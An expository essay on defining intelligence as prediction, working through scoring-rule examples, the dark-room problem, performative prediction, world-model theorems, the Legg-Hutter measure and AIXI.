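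Chen's Extended Predictive Hypothesis explicitly adds benefit to the definition of intelligence, which becomes "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". The hypothesis distinguishes *spontaneous* prediction, which is slow and needs no outside trigger (planning a route to a museum), from *reactive* prediction, which is a fast response to an event (jumping out of the way of a truck). Chen calls the ability to benefit *gainability*. It consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good the resulting states would be. A student who finds ten solutions to a mathematical problem is more likely to find an elegant one than a student who finds two, even if both predict equally well where a line of reasoning will lead.

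Chen says that Tjøstheim and Stephens left benefit out of their earlier account largely because it depends on the observer's opinion. Chen agrees that it does, and gives the example of an animal licking its wound, which looks intelligent to people who think licking helps and unintelligent to people who think it causes infection. This is not the best example, because an experiment could settle whether licking helps. No experiment can settle what counts as a benefit, which is the question raised by Chen's other examples, such as pursuing marshmallows or money. Chen argues that this dependence on opinion is acceptable because the everyday concept of intelligence already involves people's beliefs and desires. In Carnap's terms, Chen gives up some exactness to get closer to the ordinary concept.

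Under either reply, prediction alone does not define intelligence. Chen even allows that an agent with inaccurate predictions can be highly intelligent if it is good at thinking of actions. A ranking based on the Extended Predictive Hypothesis therefore needs a rule for weighing accuracy against gainability, as well as a statement of what the agent values. Prediction might be enough for one type of system. Chen reports Gamez's argument that if an AI system has a single goal and its output is its prediction, accuracy and success are the same thing. An image classifier is such a system. Chen objects that the argument fails when a system has several goals or sets its own, which is when people start to call it generally intelligent.

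### Twenty bits about spots and one about poison

An agent that always acts on its predictions can still choose badly if they are about the wrong things. Suppose that half the mushrooms in a wood are poisonous. Each mushroom also has twenty spots, each equally likely to be light or dark, and the spots have nothing to do with the poison. Someone who knows nothing about a mushroom loses 21 bits on it, one for the poison and one for each spot. A spot expert predicts all the spots correctly but knows nothing about the poison, so loses 1 bit. A forager knows whether the mushroom is poisonous but can only guess at the spots, so loses 20.

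Both agents must now decide which mushrooms to eat. Eating an edible mushroom is worth 1, eating a poisonous one is worth −10, and leaving a mushroom alone is worth 0. The spot expert would lose an average of 4.5 per mushroom eaten, so it should leave them all and gain nothing. The forager eats the safe half and gains an average of 0.5 per mushroom. The log score counts every bit equally, whatever it is about, but decisions usually depend on only a few of the things an agent could predict. The total score can therefore favour an agent that makes worse decisions because it knows more overall.

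People who build artificial agents take into account that some accurate predictions do not help an agent choose. A *world model* is an agent's internal model of how the world works and how actions change it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

Weighting questions by importance can put the forager ahead of the spot expert, but the weights depend on what somebody wants. If the poison question counts 30 times as much as a question about a spot, the spot expert loses 30 and the forager loses 20. Any weight above 20 puts the forager ahead, and forecasters who answer the questions one at a time still do best by reporting what they believe. But a painter who needs a picture of the mushroom cares about the spots and has no reason to accept the forager's weights.

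The log score was attractive because the total does not depend on how one splits up the questions, and weighting also removes this property. Suppose that in another wood a mushroom's only spot is dark exactly when the mushroom is poisonous. A forecaster knows this but can't tell which kind of mushroom it is about to see. If the examiner asks about the poison first, the forecaster loses 30 × 1 and then predicts the spot with certainty, for a total of 30. If the examiner asks about the spot first, the forecaster loses 1 and then predicts the poison with certainty, for a total of 1.

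Besides, no fixed weight matches what information is worth. With the rewards above, eating a mushroom pays only if the chance that it is edible exceeds 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Suppose the spot expert buys a test for poison that is right equally often for both kinds of mushroom:

| How often the test is right | Expected loss on the poison question, in bits | Average reward per mushroom |
|---|---|---|
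| 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.225 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.5 |

Improving the test from 50 to 80 per cent saves 0.28 bits but does not increase the payoff, because an 80 per cent test is still too unreliable to justify eating a mushroom. Improving it from 95 to 100 per cent saves 0.29 bits and increases the payoff by 0.275. A fixed weight would give the two improvements almost the same value.

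Scoring a forecast by the choice it leads to works better. Suppose the forecaster reports a chance of poison, somebody else makes the best choice according to that report, and the forecaster receives the resulting reward. The forecaster can't expect to gain by lying, because by its own beliefs no false report leads to a better choice than an honest report does. This solves the problem of relevance, but the score now measures expected reward, and somebody has to specify the rewards.

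### A door that one agent never opens

Relevant predictions can also go untested. An agent plays ten rounds in a room with two doors. In each round it opens one door and sees only what is behind that door. Door A always gives a reward of 1, which the agent knows, and door B always gives a reward of 10.

Suppose door A always pays 1, door B always pays 10, and each of two agents opens a door ten times. A cautious agent is certain that door B pays 0, so it opens door A every time. It predicts each payment correctly, so its log loss is 0 bits, and it earns 10. A curious agent thinks door B is equally likely to pay 10 or 0. It opens door B every time, loses 1 bit on the first payment, predicts correctly from then on, and earns 100. The log score ranks the cautious agent higher because the score measures only how well an agent predicts what it observes, and the cautious agent never observes anything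 that contradicts its false belief about door B.

A defender of the predictive definition might object that this is only one unlucky world, and the definition averages over many. So suppose that door B gives a reward of 0 in half of the possible worlds. In those worlds, the curious agent opens door B once and door A in the other nine rounds.

| Agent | Loss in either world, in bits | Reward if door B pays 10 | Reward if door B pays 0 | Average reward |
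|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Curious | 1 | 100 | 9 | 54.5 |

Averaging over the two worlds doesn't help, because the cautious agent predicts perfectly in both. The example also doesn't depend on the agent being certain. If the agent gives door B a 1 per cent chance of paying 10, it can expect to earn 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9 = 9.91 by trying it once, which is less than the 10 it gets from door A, so it is choosing correctly given its beliefs. In the world where door B does pay 10, the agent earns 90 less than it could have because of its belief about that door, and the log score never tests that belief.

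The examiner could instead ask each agent what would happen if it opened door B. The cautious agent would then do very badly. But the examiner would need to know what is behind door B, so comparing the agent's forecasts with what happens would no longer be enough. Untaken actions also far outnumber taken ones. With ten possible actions in each of ten rounds, there are ten billion sequences of actions, most of no interest to anyone. The examiner would have to decide which ones matter, which brings back the problem of weights.

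*If Anyone Builds It* offers what could be a better reply, that good prediction itself requires action. Predicting the physical world may require designing an experiment, building the apparatus, and changing the plan halfway through when the apparatus turns out to need stronger magnets. A predictor that never tried anything would eventually do badly on hard questions. This is true if the agent can't avoid those questions. If the examiner sent both agents through door B in an eleventh round, the curious agent would win. But when agents choose what they observe, the cautious one can keep its perfect record forever.

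### Whether prediction is necessary

Prediction could still be necessary for intelligence in light of these cases, but some researchers have doubted even this. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to its surroundings without representing them internally.

In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, Goertzel (2012) granted that prediction and reward are closely related to intelligence in humans and animals, but questioned whether this extends to minds far beyond the human level. Such minds might not experience time as a linear flow, so prediction might be only partly relevant to them. Pursuing rewards might be a habit of early minds that live with scarcity. Goertzel also quoted Matt Mahoney, who named evolution, humanity and the internet as systems that already exceed the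 human brain in knowledge and computing power. Mahoney did not think that any of these systems' intelligence was related to prediction.

Goertzel called these thoughts speculative, along with the link between Solomonoff induction and real intelligence. Mahoney's examples are not very strong. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the stock market, which is a part of humanity, predicts short-term share prices better than almost any individual. A mind that experiences time strangely might still have to cause one event before another.

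Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, gave a mathematical argument for the other side. They proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, whether or not anybody designed it to have one. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two possible actions.
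- The chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and these chances never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions.
- The agent observes the whole state.
- The agent receives a goal and always takes the same action for a given goal and history.
- For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

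A goal here is an ordered list of outcomes, each to be achieved now, at the next step or eventually. It can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The number δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Then one can work out an estimate of P just by giving the agent different goals and watching what it does, and for n greater than 1 the estimate satisfies

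error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on all goals of up to 101 steps, the error for a probability of 1/2 is at most 0.1. The error shrinks as the agent gets better or manages longer goals.

The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two bets. Suppose a door opens on 35 per cent of pushes, and the agent has to push it 20 times. It first presses a left button to bet that the door will open at most k times, or a right button to bet that it will open more than k times, and it achieves its goal if the bet is correct. The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only pick the likelier bet. The chance of at most 6 openings is 42 per cent and the chance of at most 7 is 60 per cent. An optimal agent therefore presses the right button for every k up to 6 and the left button from 7 onwards.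 An observer can infer from this switch that the door opens on about a third of pushes, even though the agent never stated a probability.

The theorem explains what is wrong with the cautious agent at the two doors. If its goal were to collect a payment of 10, it would never succeed, whereas the best agent always would. An agent with only a few goals can get by knowing much less, but one that can handle every goal has to know about every action in every state, including actions that most goals never call for. It also has to know about the mushroom's spots as well as its poison, because some goals depend on the spots.

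How much less depends on the goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent's goals concern only its next step, we can learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices, even if it is a perfect agent. Agents can also neglect rare events. If an event has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the agent with 101-step goals can be off by about 0.002, which is twenty times the true value. That error could be serious if the event is a disaster.

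Real agents rarely meet a success guarantee for every goal, so the researchers tested the method on agents that don't. They trained the agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's guarantee useless, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would suggest. These results are encouraging, although the environment was tiny.

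Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. Without that limit, an agent could toss a coin between the two bets, achieve at least half the best possible chance of success, and reveal nothing. The agent also no longer has to observe the whole state. The result holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals are about the real states and the agent can achieve one without noticing. In the proof, an optimal agent can move at random after its first action, and only that first choice between the bets requires any knowledge. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals are about what the agent observes, and that it might fail if the agent also has to be quick. Both conditions apply to most animals and robots,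 so we can conclude less about them from the extension than its title suggests.

Richens and colleagues state that they have shown that an agent "contains" a model in the sense that its policy encodes one, not that the agent uses the model to plan. In principle, the agent could be an enormous table that lists an action for every goal and history. Somebody else could extract accurate predictions from the table, but the agent might never make one, so an examiner would have no forecasts to score. The theorem therefore shows that general success requires the information that good predictions need, but not that the agent has to make predictions.

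Richens and colleagues also note that an agent might have learned a good model and still fail at its goals because it plans badly, as the person without the umbrella does. So what an agent knows about how the world works limits how widely it can succeed, but the agent may fall well short of that limit.

The theorem is a fuller answer to Brooks than to Goertzel. At least in the simple worlds it covers, an agent built without an explicit model must still acquire the information such a model would contain if it is to achieve many long goals. Goertzel's doubt about prediction is therefore much weaker for any superintelligence that can pursue such goals, however it experiences time. But the theorem assumes that an agent's ability consists in achieving goals, and Goertzel doubted whether the pursuit of reward would characterise a superintelligence at all.

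## Predictors that make their world easier to predict

Legg calls an environment *passive* if the agent's actions do not influence what it later observes, and *active* if they do. An astronomer predicting an eclipse is in a passive environment, because the prediction has no effect on the moon. Chess is active because a player's moves affect what the opponent does next. In one of Legg's examples, a pebble moves around a ring of 20 cells according to the roll of a die. The environment is passive if the agent can only watch, and active if the agent can choose whether the pebble moves clockwise or anticlockwise. The agent's actions can still affect its rewards in a passive environment. Someone who guesses the next symbol in a sequence may win or lose depending on the guess, but the guess does not change the sequence.

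In such a sequence, a mistake adds to the predictor's loss only at that step. The guarantee for Solomonoff induction depends on this. In an active environment, an agent can reduce its loss either by predicting better or by making what it has to predict easier, and the log score does not distinguish between the two. The cautious agent at the two doors kept a perfect record by never opening one of them. An agent with more influence over its surroundings can do much more to make them easy to predict.

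### The dark room

Suppose an agent has to predict what it will see in a room where a machine tosses a fair coin at every step. No predictor can average a loss below 1 bit per toss. The room next door is dark and silent, and an agent that expects nothing to happen there loses 0 bits. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that leaves the coin room after the first toss loses 1 bit, compared with 1,000 bits if it stays.

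Skill does not help the agent that stays with the coin. Even with the biased coin from earlier, a forecaster that knew the bias would still lose about 720 bits, whereas the agent in the dark room needs no skill to predict well. Defining intelligence as predictive success therefore favours an agent that moves to the dark room and stays there. Covering its eyes would work just as well. Researchers call this the *dark-room problem* and have mostly discussed it as an objection to the predictive-processing theory of the brain.

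Averaging over many worlds does not help, because an agent can look for the most predictable place in each one. Suppose there are four other rooms, one dark and three with coins, and four equally likely worlds, one for each place the dark room could be. An agent that tries the rooms in turn loses 1 bit on the first coin, at most 3 bits on coins in the wrong rooms, and 2 bits because it did not know where the dark room was. It loses at most 6 bits in each world, whereas an agent that stays put loses 1,000. If one agent does better than another in every world, it also does better on average, whatever the weights. Including worlds with no easily predicted place hardly changes the result, because searching them adds little loss. The result would reverse only if the prior put a lot of weight on worlds where searching greatly increases the loss, for example because the agent gets locked in a noisier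 room, and a preference for simple worlds gives no reason to do that.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecaster may be able to make its world easier to predict just by announcing its forecasts. Suppose depositors trust a forecaster's announcements about a bank. If it announces a 2 per cent chance of a run, depositors stay calm and the chance is indeed 2 per cent. If it announces 99 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected loss is 0.14 bits for the first and 0.08 bits for the second, so the forecaster gets a better score by making the announcement that makes a run almost certain.

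Forecasts can also make themselves less accurate. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast of a disease's spread that may look wrong in hindsight because it led the authorities to act. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers both kinds of effect.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the subject a formal framework. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about, as when a bank considers a borrower risky, charges a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely. Let D(θ) be the distribution of outcomes that results from using the forecasting rule θ. They then distinguish two ways in which a rule can be the best:

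- A rule θ is *performatively stable* if no other rule would have a lower expected loss on D(θ), the outcomes that θ itself brings about.
- A rule θ is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest expected loss when each rule faces the outcomes that it would bring about.

A coin whose bias depends on the forecast shows the difference. The example follows one by Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers chosen for illustration. If the forecaster announces a chance q of heads, the true chance becomes 0.575 + 0.25q. The loss is the squared difference between q and the result, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

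| Announced chance of heads | True chance of heads | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.190 |
| 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.179 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.170 |
| 1.00 | 0.825 | 0.175 |

The stable forecast is 0.767, because announcing it makes the coin's actual chance 0.767. The optimal forecast is 0.90, an exaggeration that makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which outweighs the penalty for being wrong about the chance. Neither the quadratic score nor the log score makes the accurate forecast optimal here, although both do in a passive world. Under the log score, announcing 0.85 has an expected loss of 0.766 bits, compared with 0.784 for the accurate forecast.

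A forecaster that keeps correcting itself will find the stable forecast. If it announces 0.70, it observes heads 75 per cent of the time, so it next announces 0.75, then 0.7625, and so on towards 0.767. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and curves upwards steeply enough, and if a small change in the forecasting rule changes the outcomes only slightly. They also gave conditions under which stable and optimal rules are close together. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where retraining converges to the stable rule with the highest possible loss.

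Accuracy in this sense therefore guarantees little. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape outcomes and whose predictions no test with limited computing power can distinguish from those outcomes. It also considers whether such predictors are valuable. Their value to the bank's depositors depends on which accurate forecast the predictor makes. A ranking by total loss puts the optimal forecast first, so a forecaster would rank as more intelligent for exaggerating about the coin or causing the bank run.

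### Whether a dark room would be surprising

Defenders of predictive processing usually reply that a dark room would surprise most animals. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this reply in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). According to Friston's free-energy principle, organisms survive by keeping their surprise low over time. Surprise is the organism's log loss on what it senses, and free energy is an upper bound on surprise.

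Friston distinguishes between H(s), which measures how varied the sensory signals are, and H(s | m), which measures their average surprise for an agent with the model m. The model includes the agent's body and whatever evolution has built into it. In a dark room H(s) is low, but H(s | m) may be high. If an animal's model gives darkness a 1 per cent chance at any moment, each dark moment carries 6.6 bits of surprise, far more than the coin would. Friston compares this to arriving at a football match and finding the ground empty. Species that have evolved to live in caves would not find the dark surprising, so on this view a dark room attracts only creatures that are adapted to it.

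This works only if the animal's expectation resists the evidence. Suppose an agent starts as if it had seen 99 bright moments and 1 dark one, then updates on what it sees, as a good forecaster would. After 1,000 dark moments, it gives darkness a chance of 1,001 in 1,100 and loses only 0.14 bits per step, less than it would with the coin. But an expectation that stays fixed however long the dark lasts works as a goal, like the body's temperature setpoint.

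Thornton made a more general objection. How surprising something is depends on the agent's model, so almost any behaviour reduces surprise under some model. He imagined four robots that film football matches, each assigning different probabilities to its camera images. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot moves around to get a sharper edge and crashes into a barrier. Another considers blobs normal and does nothing. A third expects texture, wanders off, and ends up in front of a tartan flag. The last one recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. All four minimize surprise under their own models. If agents can have any model, the principle is true by definition, and if they have no built-in model, it implies that they would all go to the dark room.

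Friston answered that only one model has the lowest average surprise in a given environment, and that evolution selects it. Clark doubted this, because many kinds of animal live in a wood and it is unclear what would make one of them optimal. Friston also said that one could rank woodland creatures by their average surprise. He was talking about fitness. Used to rank intelligence, this measure would bring back the dark room problem, because a creature perfectly adapted to an empty cave would rank above a fox.

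### Goals written as expectations

The dispute resumed in 2020, when Sun and Firestone considered in *The Dark Room Problem* the suggestion that hunger would drive an agent out of the room. But hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. The philosopher Colin Klein had pointed out that an agent can lie there and correctly expect to get hungrier and hungrier and then die. In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), Klein argued that the proposed solutions are either empirically inadequate or too hard to compute.

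Sun and Firestone accept that an agent would leave a dark room if it predicted that it does not linger in such rooms. But they object that such predictions are either false or can explain anything. If we dance because we predict that we won't stay still, and give to charity because we predict good deeds, no behaviour could count against the theory. They compare this to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky replied that "reinforcement", used this way, explains nothing.

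Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, answered that agents make optimistic predictions, such as that they will have enough glucose during a famine, and then act to make them come true. In this view, there is no essential difference between a goal and a prediction. An agent changes the world to fit a prediction if its *precision*, the agent's confidence in it, is high, and changes the prediction if its precision is low. A child who wants to be brilliant at maths but finds that she isn't may revise her expectation, which turns something like a goal into something like a belief.

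In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone argued that this reintroduces desires, because which predictions count as optimistic depends on what the agent wants. Most people would consider a feast with friends an optimistic forecast, but an ascetic might hope for a day of solitary meditation. They also pointed out that people sometimes try to prevent what they predict. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may take less cash or ask friends to keep watch. If predictions drove action in the way the theory describes, the expectation should make this person drink more.

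Another defence appeals to curiosity. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argued that an agent minimizing its long-term prediction error will explore, and so leave the room. Exploring helps if the agent will later have to predict what is outside. But if it can stay in the dark forever, its long-term error there is already zero. Sun and Firestone add that the defence does not specify how long the long term is, and that a dying patient who takes one last exciting trip has little time to benefit from better predictions.

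Researchers who work on active inference, the branch of the theory that deals with action, are often open about where the goals come from. *A neuro-inspired computational framework for AGI* states that active inference encodes goals and preferences as prior beliefs about preferred states. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, which predates the 2020 exchange, found that the state with the least free energy is one where the agent's model fits its environment and, if the agent has preferences, one that it also prefers. In *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, the designers give an artificial agent one preference distribution for exploring and treat the task as a separate preference to be specified.

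Some defenders dislike the appeal to optimism. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent that sought dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" about ending up in one. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, addresses the criticism that the theory has no place for desire, and tries to derive desire from inferences about the agent's own feelings and about how much confidence to place in possible actions.

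This may turn out to be a good account of brains, but as a definition of intelligence it is no longer about prediction alone. Suppose an agent's fixed expectations give being fed a probability of 1/2 and being hungry a probability of 1/8. Being fed then carries 1 bit of surprise and being hungry carries 3, so the agent acts as if being fed were worth 2 units more. In general, minimizing surprise relative to fixed expectations is the same as maximizing a utility function equal to the logarithm of the expected probabilities. Active inference adds a bonus for gaining information, but somebody still has to choose the expectations, which determine the agent's goals.

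### Fixed questions

One can try to save the predictive definition without adding goals by giving all agents the same questions, as in what Legg calls a sequence prediction problem. In one example, an agent predicts the digits of π and receives a reward of 1 for a correct digit, reduced by 1/9 for each unit of error. The agent cannot change the digits, so it cannot raise its score by making its world easier to predict, as it could by retreating to a dark room. Under the log score, an agent again does best in expectation by reporting the probabilities it believes, and the guarantee for Solomonoff induction applies again.

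The examiner has to make sure that the answers cannot affect the outcomes, so questions about a bank are unsuitable if its depositors hear the forecasts. More importantly, an agent that only answers questions never chooses what to observe, so a scientist gets no credit for designing good experiments. The examiner could instead let each agent explore a world for 1,000 steps and then test all of them in a fresh copy of it. An agent that spent its time in the dark would do badly. The copy has to be fresh because an agent might otherwise use its 1,000 steps to switch off the coin machine. But this exam still needs a list of questions, and nobody can weight such a list without knowing what the answers are for, as the example of the mushrooms' spots and poison showed.

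### Subtracting the loss that no predictor could avoid

Alternatively, the examiner can let agents go where they like and subtract from each agent's loss the loss of an informed predictor, one that knows the true world and sees the same observations. The difference is the agent's *regret*. If all agents face the same questions, the amount subtracted is the same for each, so their ranking doesn't change. Suppose that, besides the dark room and the coin room, there is a room where a lamp repeats a pattern of ten flashes and pauses. All 1,024 possible patterns are equally likely, so an agent loses 10 bits while it learns the pattern and nothing after that.

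| Where the agent spends 1,000 steps | Agent's loss, in bits | Informed predictor's loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin room | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Lamp room | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The dark room no longer beats the coin room, but both now beat the lamp room, the only one with anything to learn. An agent that wants low regret should avoid everywhere it could learn something. The cautious agent at the two doors also has no regret, because it predicts everything it sees.

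Regret works better for forecasts that change the outcome. For the coin that responds to its forecast, announcing 0.767 has a regret of 0 and announcing 0.90 has a regret of 0.01, so the forecaster no longer gains by exaggerating. Both forecasts about the bank have a regret of 0, so the forecaster has no incentive either to cause a run or to avoid causing one.

This is because the comparison uses only the outcomes that happened. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) makes the same distinction between stability, which judges predictions in hindsight on the data they led to, and optimality, which compares them with what would have happened under other predictions. To make regret account for the bank run, an examiner could score each alternative forecast on the outcome it would have led to. But then the calm forecast has a regret of 0.06 bits because a run would have been easier to predict, and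 the forecaster again has a reason to cause one.

The same happens with rooms if the informed predictor may choose its own path. It goes straight to the dark room, so an agent that stays with the coin has a regret of 1,000 bits. This comparison can also be unfair. Suppose an agent faces two unmarked doors, one to the dark room and one to the coin room, and can't leave either room once inside. An agent without inside information can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, its regret grows by 1 bit per step forever. Legg uses a similar pair of doors, one to endless reward and one to none, to show that no general agent can match an informed one in every active environment.

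## Intelligence as achieving goals across possible worlds

An agent benefits from its predictions only by acting on them, so a definition of intelligence can score the results of those actions directly. An agent that hides in a dark room would then score badly, unless its world happens to reward sitting in the dark. But scoring results requires goals, which the predictive definition was meant to avoid.

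Legg and Hutter gave the best-known definition of this kind. They collected informal definitions from psychologists and others, and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their definition lists no mental abilities. Lewis Terman had defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, but then abstract thinking has to be defined. V. A. C. Henmon's definition included the knowledge somebody possesses, which might make a library intelligent. For Legg and Hutter, memory and reasoning count only through their effect on success, and an agent may succeed through abilities that humans lack. An agent without any goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence.

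### From a sentence to a formula

The goals come from the environments. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The payments define the goal, so nobody has to explain the game. If the coins are fair, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, "two" is right 64 per cent of the time and "one" only 32 per cent, so an agent that can learn will switch to "two".

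Measuring achievement is harder, because agents earn rewards at different times. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step. A second explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps, the first agent has earned 90 and the second has earned 36. Their totals are equal after 640 steps, and after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900.

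One solution is to discount later rewards, for example by multiplying them by 0.95 for every step of delay. A reward of 0.7 then counts as 0.42 after 10 steps and about 0.004 after 100, so the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. But however far ahead a discount rate leads the agent to plan, some task requires planning further. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter also considered weighting the reward at step i by 1/i², which makes an agent look ahead in proportion to its age. They settled on a simpler rule, that the total reward from an environment can never exceed 1. The timing of rewards then becomes part of how each environment is defined.

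The definition covers every environment that a computer could simulate. A wider set would include environments whose rules have no finite description, which nobody could use in a test. The set still includes environments that involve chance, because a computer can calculate the probabilities for an endless run of coin tosses even though it can't produce the exact results.

The *Legg-Hutter measure*, which they call universal intelligence, puts these choices together:

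Υ(π) = the sum, over all μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ (upsilon) is the score, and π is the agent's policy.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, so 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight.

The weights add up to at most 1 because no program for the reference machine is the beginning of another. Every score therefore lies between 0 and 1.

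K brings Occam's razor into the measure by rewarding agents, on average, for expecting simple rules. An agent that expects them can still do worse in a particular world. In another example by Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. Any intelligent player will be saying yes by the 13th note, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and live, and so do better in this world. But a program for this world has to specify the exception at the 13th note. The same game without the exception has a shorter program, so it gets more weight, and the dim player loses money in it.

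### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there are only three worlds, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32.

| Agent | Reward in 2-bit world | Reward in 3-bit world | Reward in 5-bit world | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the simplest world | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Generalist | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Specialist in the most complex world | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
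| Perfect except in the simplest world | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.16 |

The generalist scores slightly higher than the agent that specializes in the simplest world, but would score lower if it earned less than about 0.62 in each world. The agent in the last row has mastered two of the three worlds and still ranks below a specialist that has mastered only one. Under this measure, generality is an advantage only if it includes the simple worlds.

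IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is an extreme specialist. It earns a high reward in the world of chess, but that world takes many bits to specify, so the reward adds almost nothing to Deep Blue's score. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. The learner takes the action with the best record 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. It would play chess very badly, but it can exploit regularities in many simple worlds.

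They then improve the learner in stages. If its table also covers the step before last, it can succeed in a world that rewards changing action at every step. If it adds up the next two rewards instead of looking only at the next one, it can use a playground slide. Resting at the bottom at step k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives no reward but lets the agent slide down at the next step, and sliding down at step k gives 2^(−k). An agent that always rests receives 1/16 in total, whereas one that alternates between climbing and sliding receives 1/3. A learner that considers only its next reward will rest, apart from its occasional random moves.

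These comparisons are plausible, but Legg and Hutter argue for them informally, and they admit that it is usually hard to show which of two more complex agents scores higher. They don't know where humans would rank either. Much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, so a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. If so, the measure would differ greatly from the ordinary concept of intelligence.

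### How AIXI gets the highest score

*AIXI*, an ideal agent that Hutter defined before the measure existed, has the highest possible score. To see what such an agent has to do, imagine a lottery that draws a world with chances equal to the weights and puts the agent in it without telling it which world it is. (Any leftover chance leads to no reward.) The agent's expected reward in the lottery is its Legg-Hutter score, so the best agent is the one that plays the lottery best. At each step, AIXI does the following:

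1. It uses Bayes' rule to update the weights of all computable worlds on what it has observed so far.
2. It uses the weighted mixture of worlds to predict which observations and rewards would follow from every possible course of action.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step.

Prediction is therefore one component of AIXI. AIXI's world model is the mixture, a version of Solomonoff induction that takes the agent's actions into account. The agent also needs rewards, which measure how good the predicted outcomes are, and a search for the action it predicts will lead to the most reward.

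In the two rooms from earlier, an agent built this way would follow Probe if the steady world had a weight of 3/4, because no policy scores more than Probe's 3.75. But in the alternating world it would collect one reward less than Pace. AIXI is best only on average, and in any single world a specialist can do at least as well.

AIXI unsurprisingly comes first, since Hutter had designed the ordering behind the measure to reflect AIXI's equations. Legg and Hutter give better evidence of its ability with a theorem that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any class of environments where a general agent can do so. These classes include problems with a fixed set of states where the agent can always return to any state, so no mistake is permanent.

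No computer can run AIXI, and *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that AIXI's ideal policy maximises reward without accounting for the agent's own computation.

The idea is still useful as a fixed point for thinking about progress. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, 2026) describes a continuum of machine intelligence that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence, informally defined as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, to an endpoint called Universal AI. The theory of the endpoint gives this account some formal grounding, but it can't be used to measure how far along the continuum a given system is. The paper's extrapolations instead use measurable trends, such as combined growth of about ten times a year from better hardware, more investment and more efficient algorithms.

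### An agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI repeats its entire search after every observation, without reusing earlier work. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) defines an alternative, *Self-AIXI*, that replaces most of this search with prediction. Self-AIXI has a mixture of possible policies as well as a mixture of possible worlds, and it updates the policy mixture on its own actions as if it were observing another agent. To evaluate an action, it predicts what will happen if it takes that action now and then behaves as it expects to. It takes the action with the highest value.

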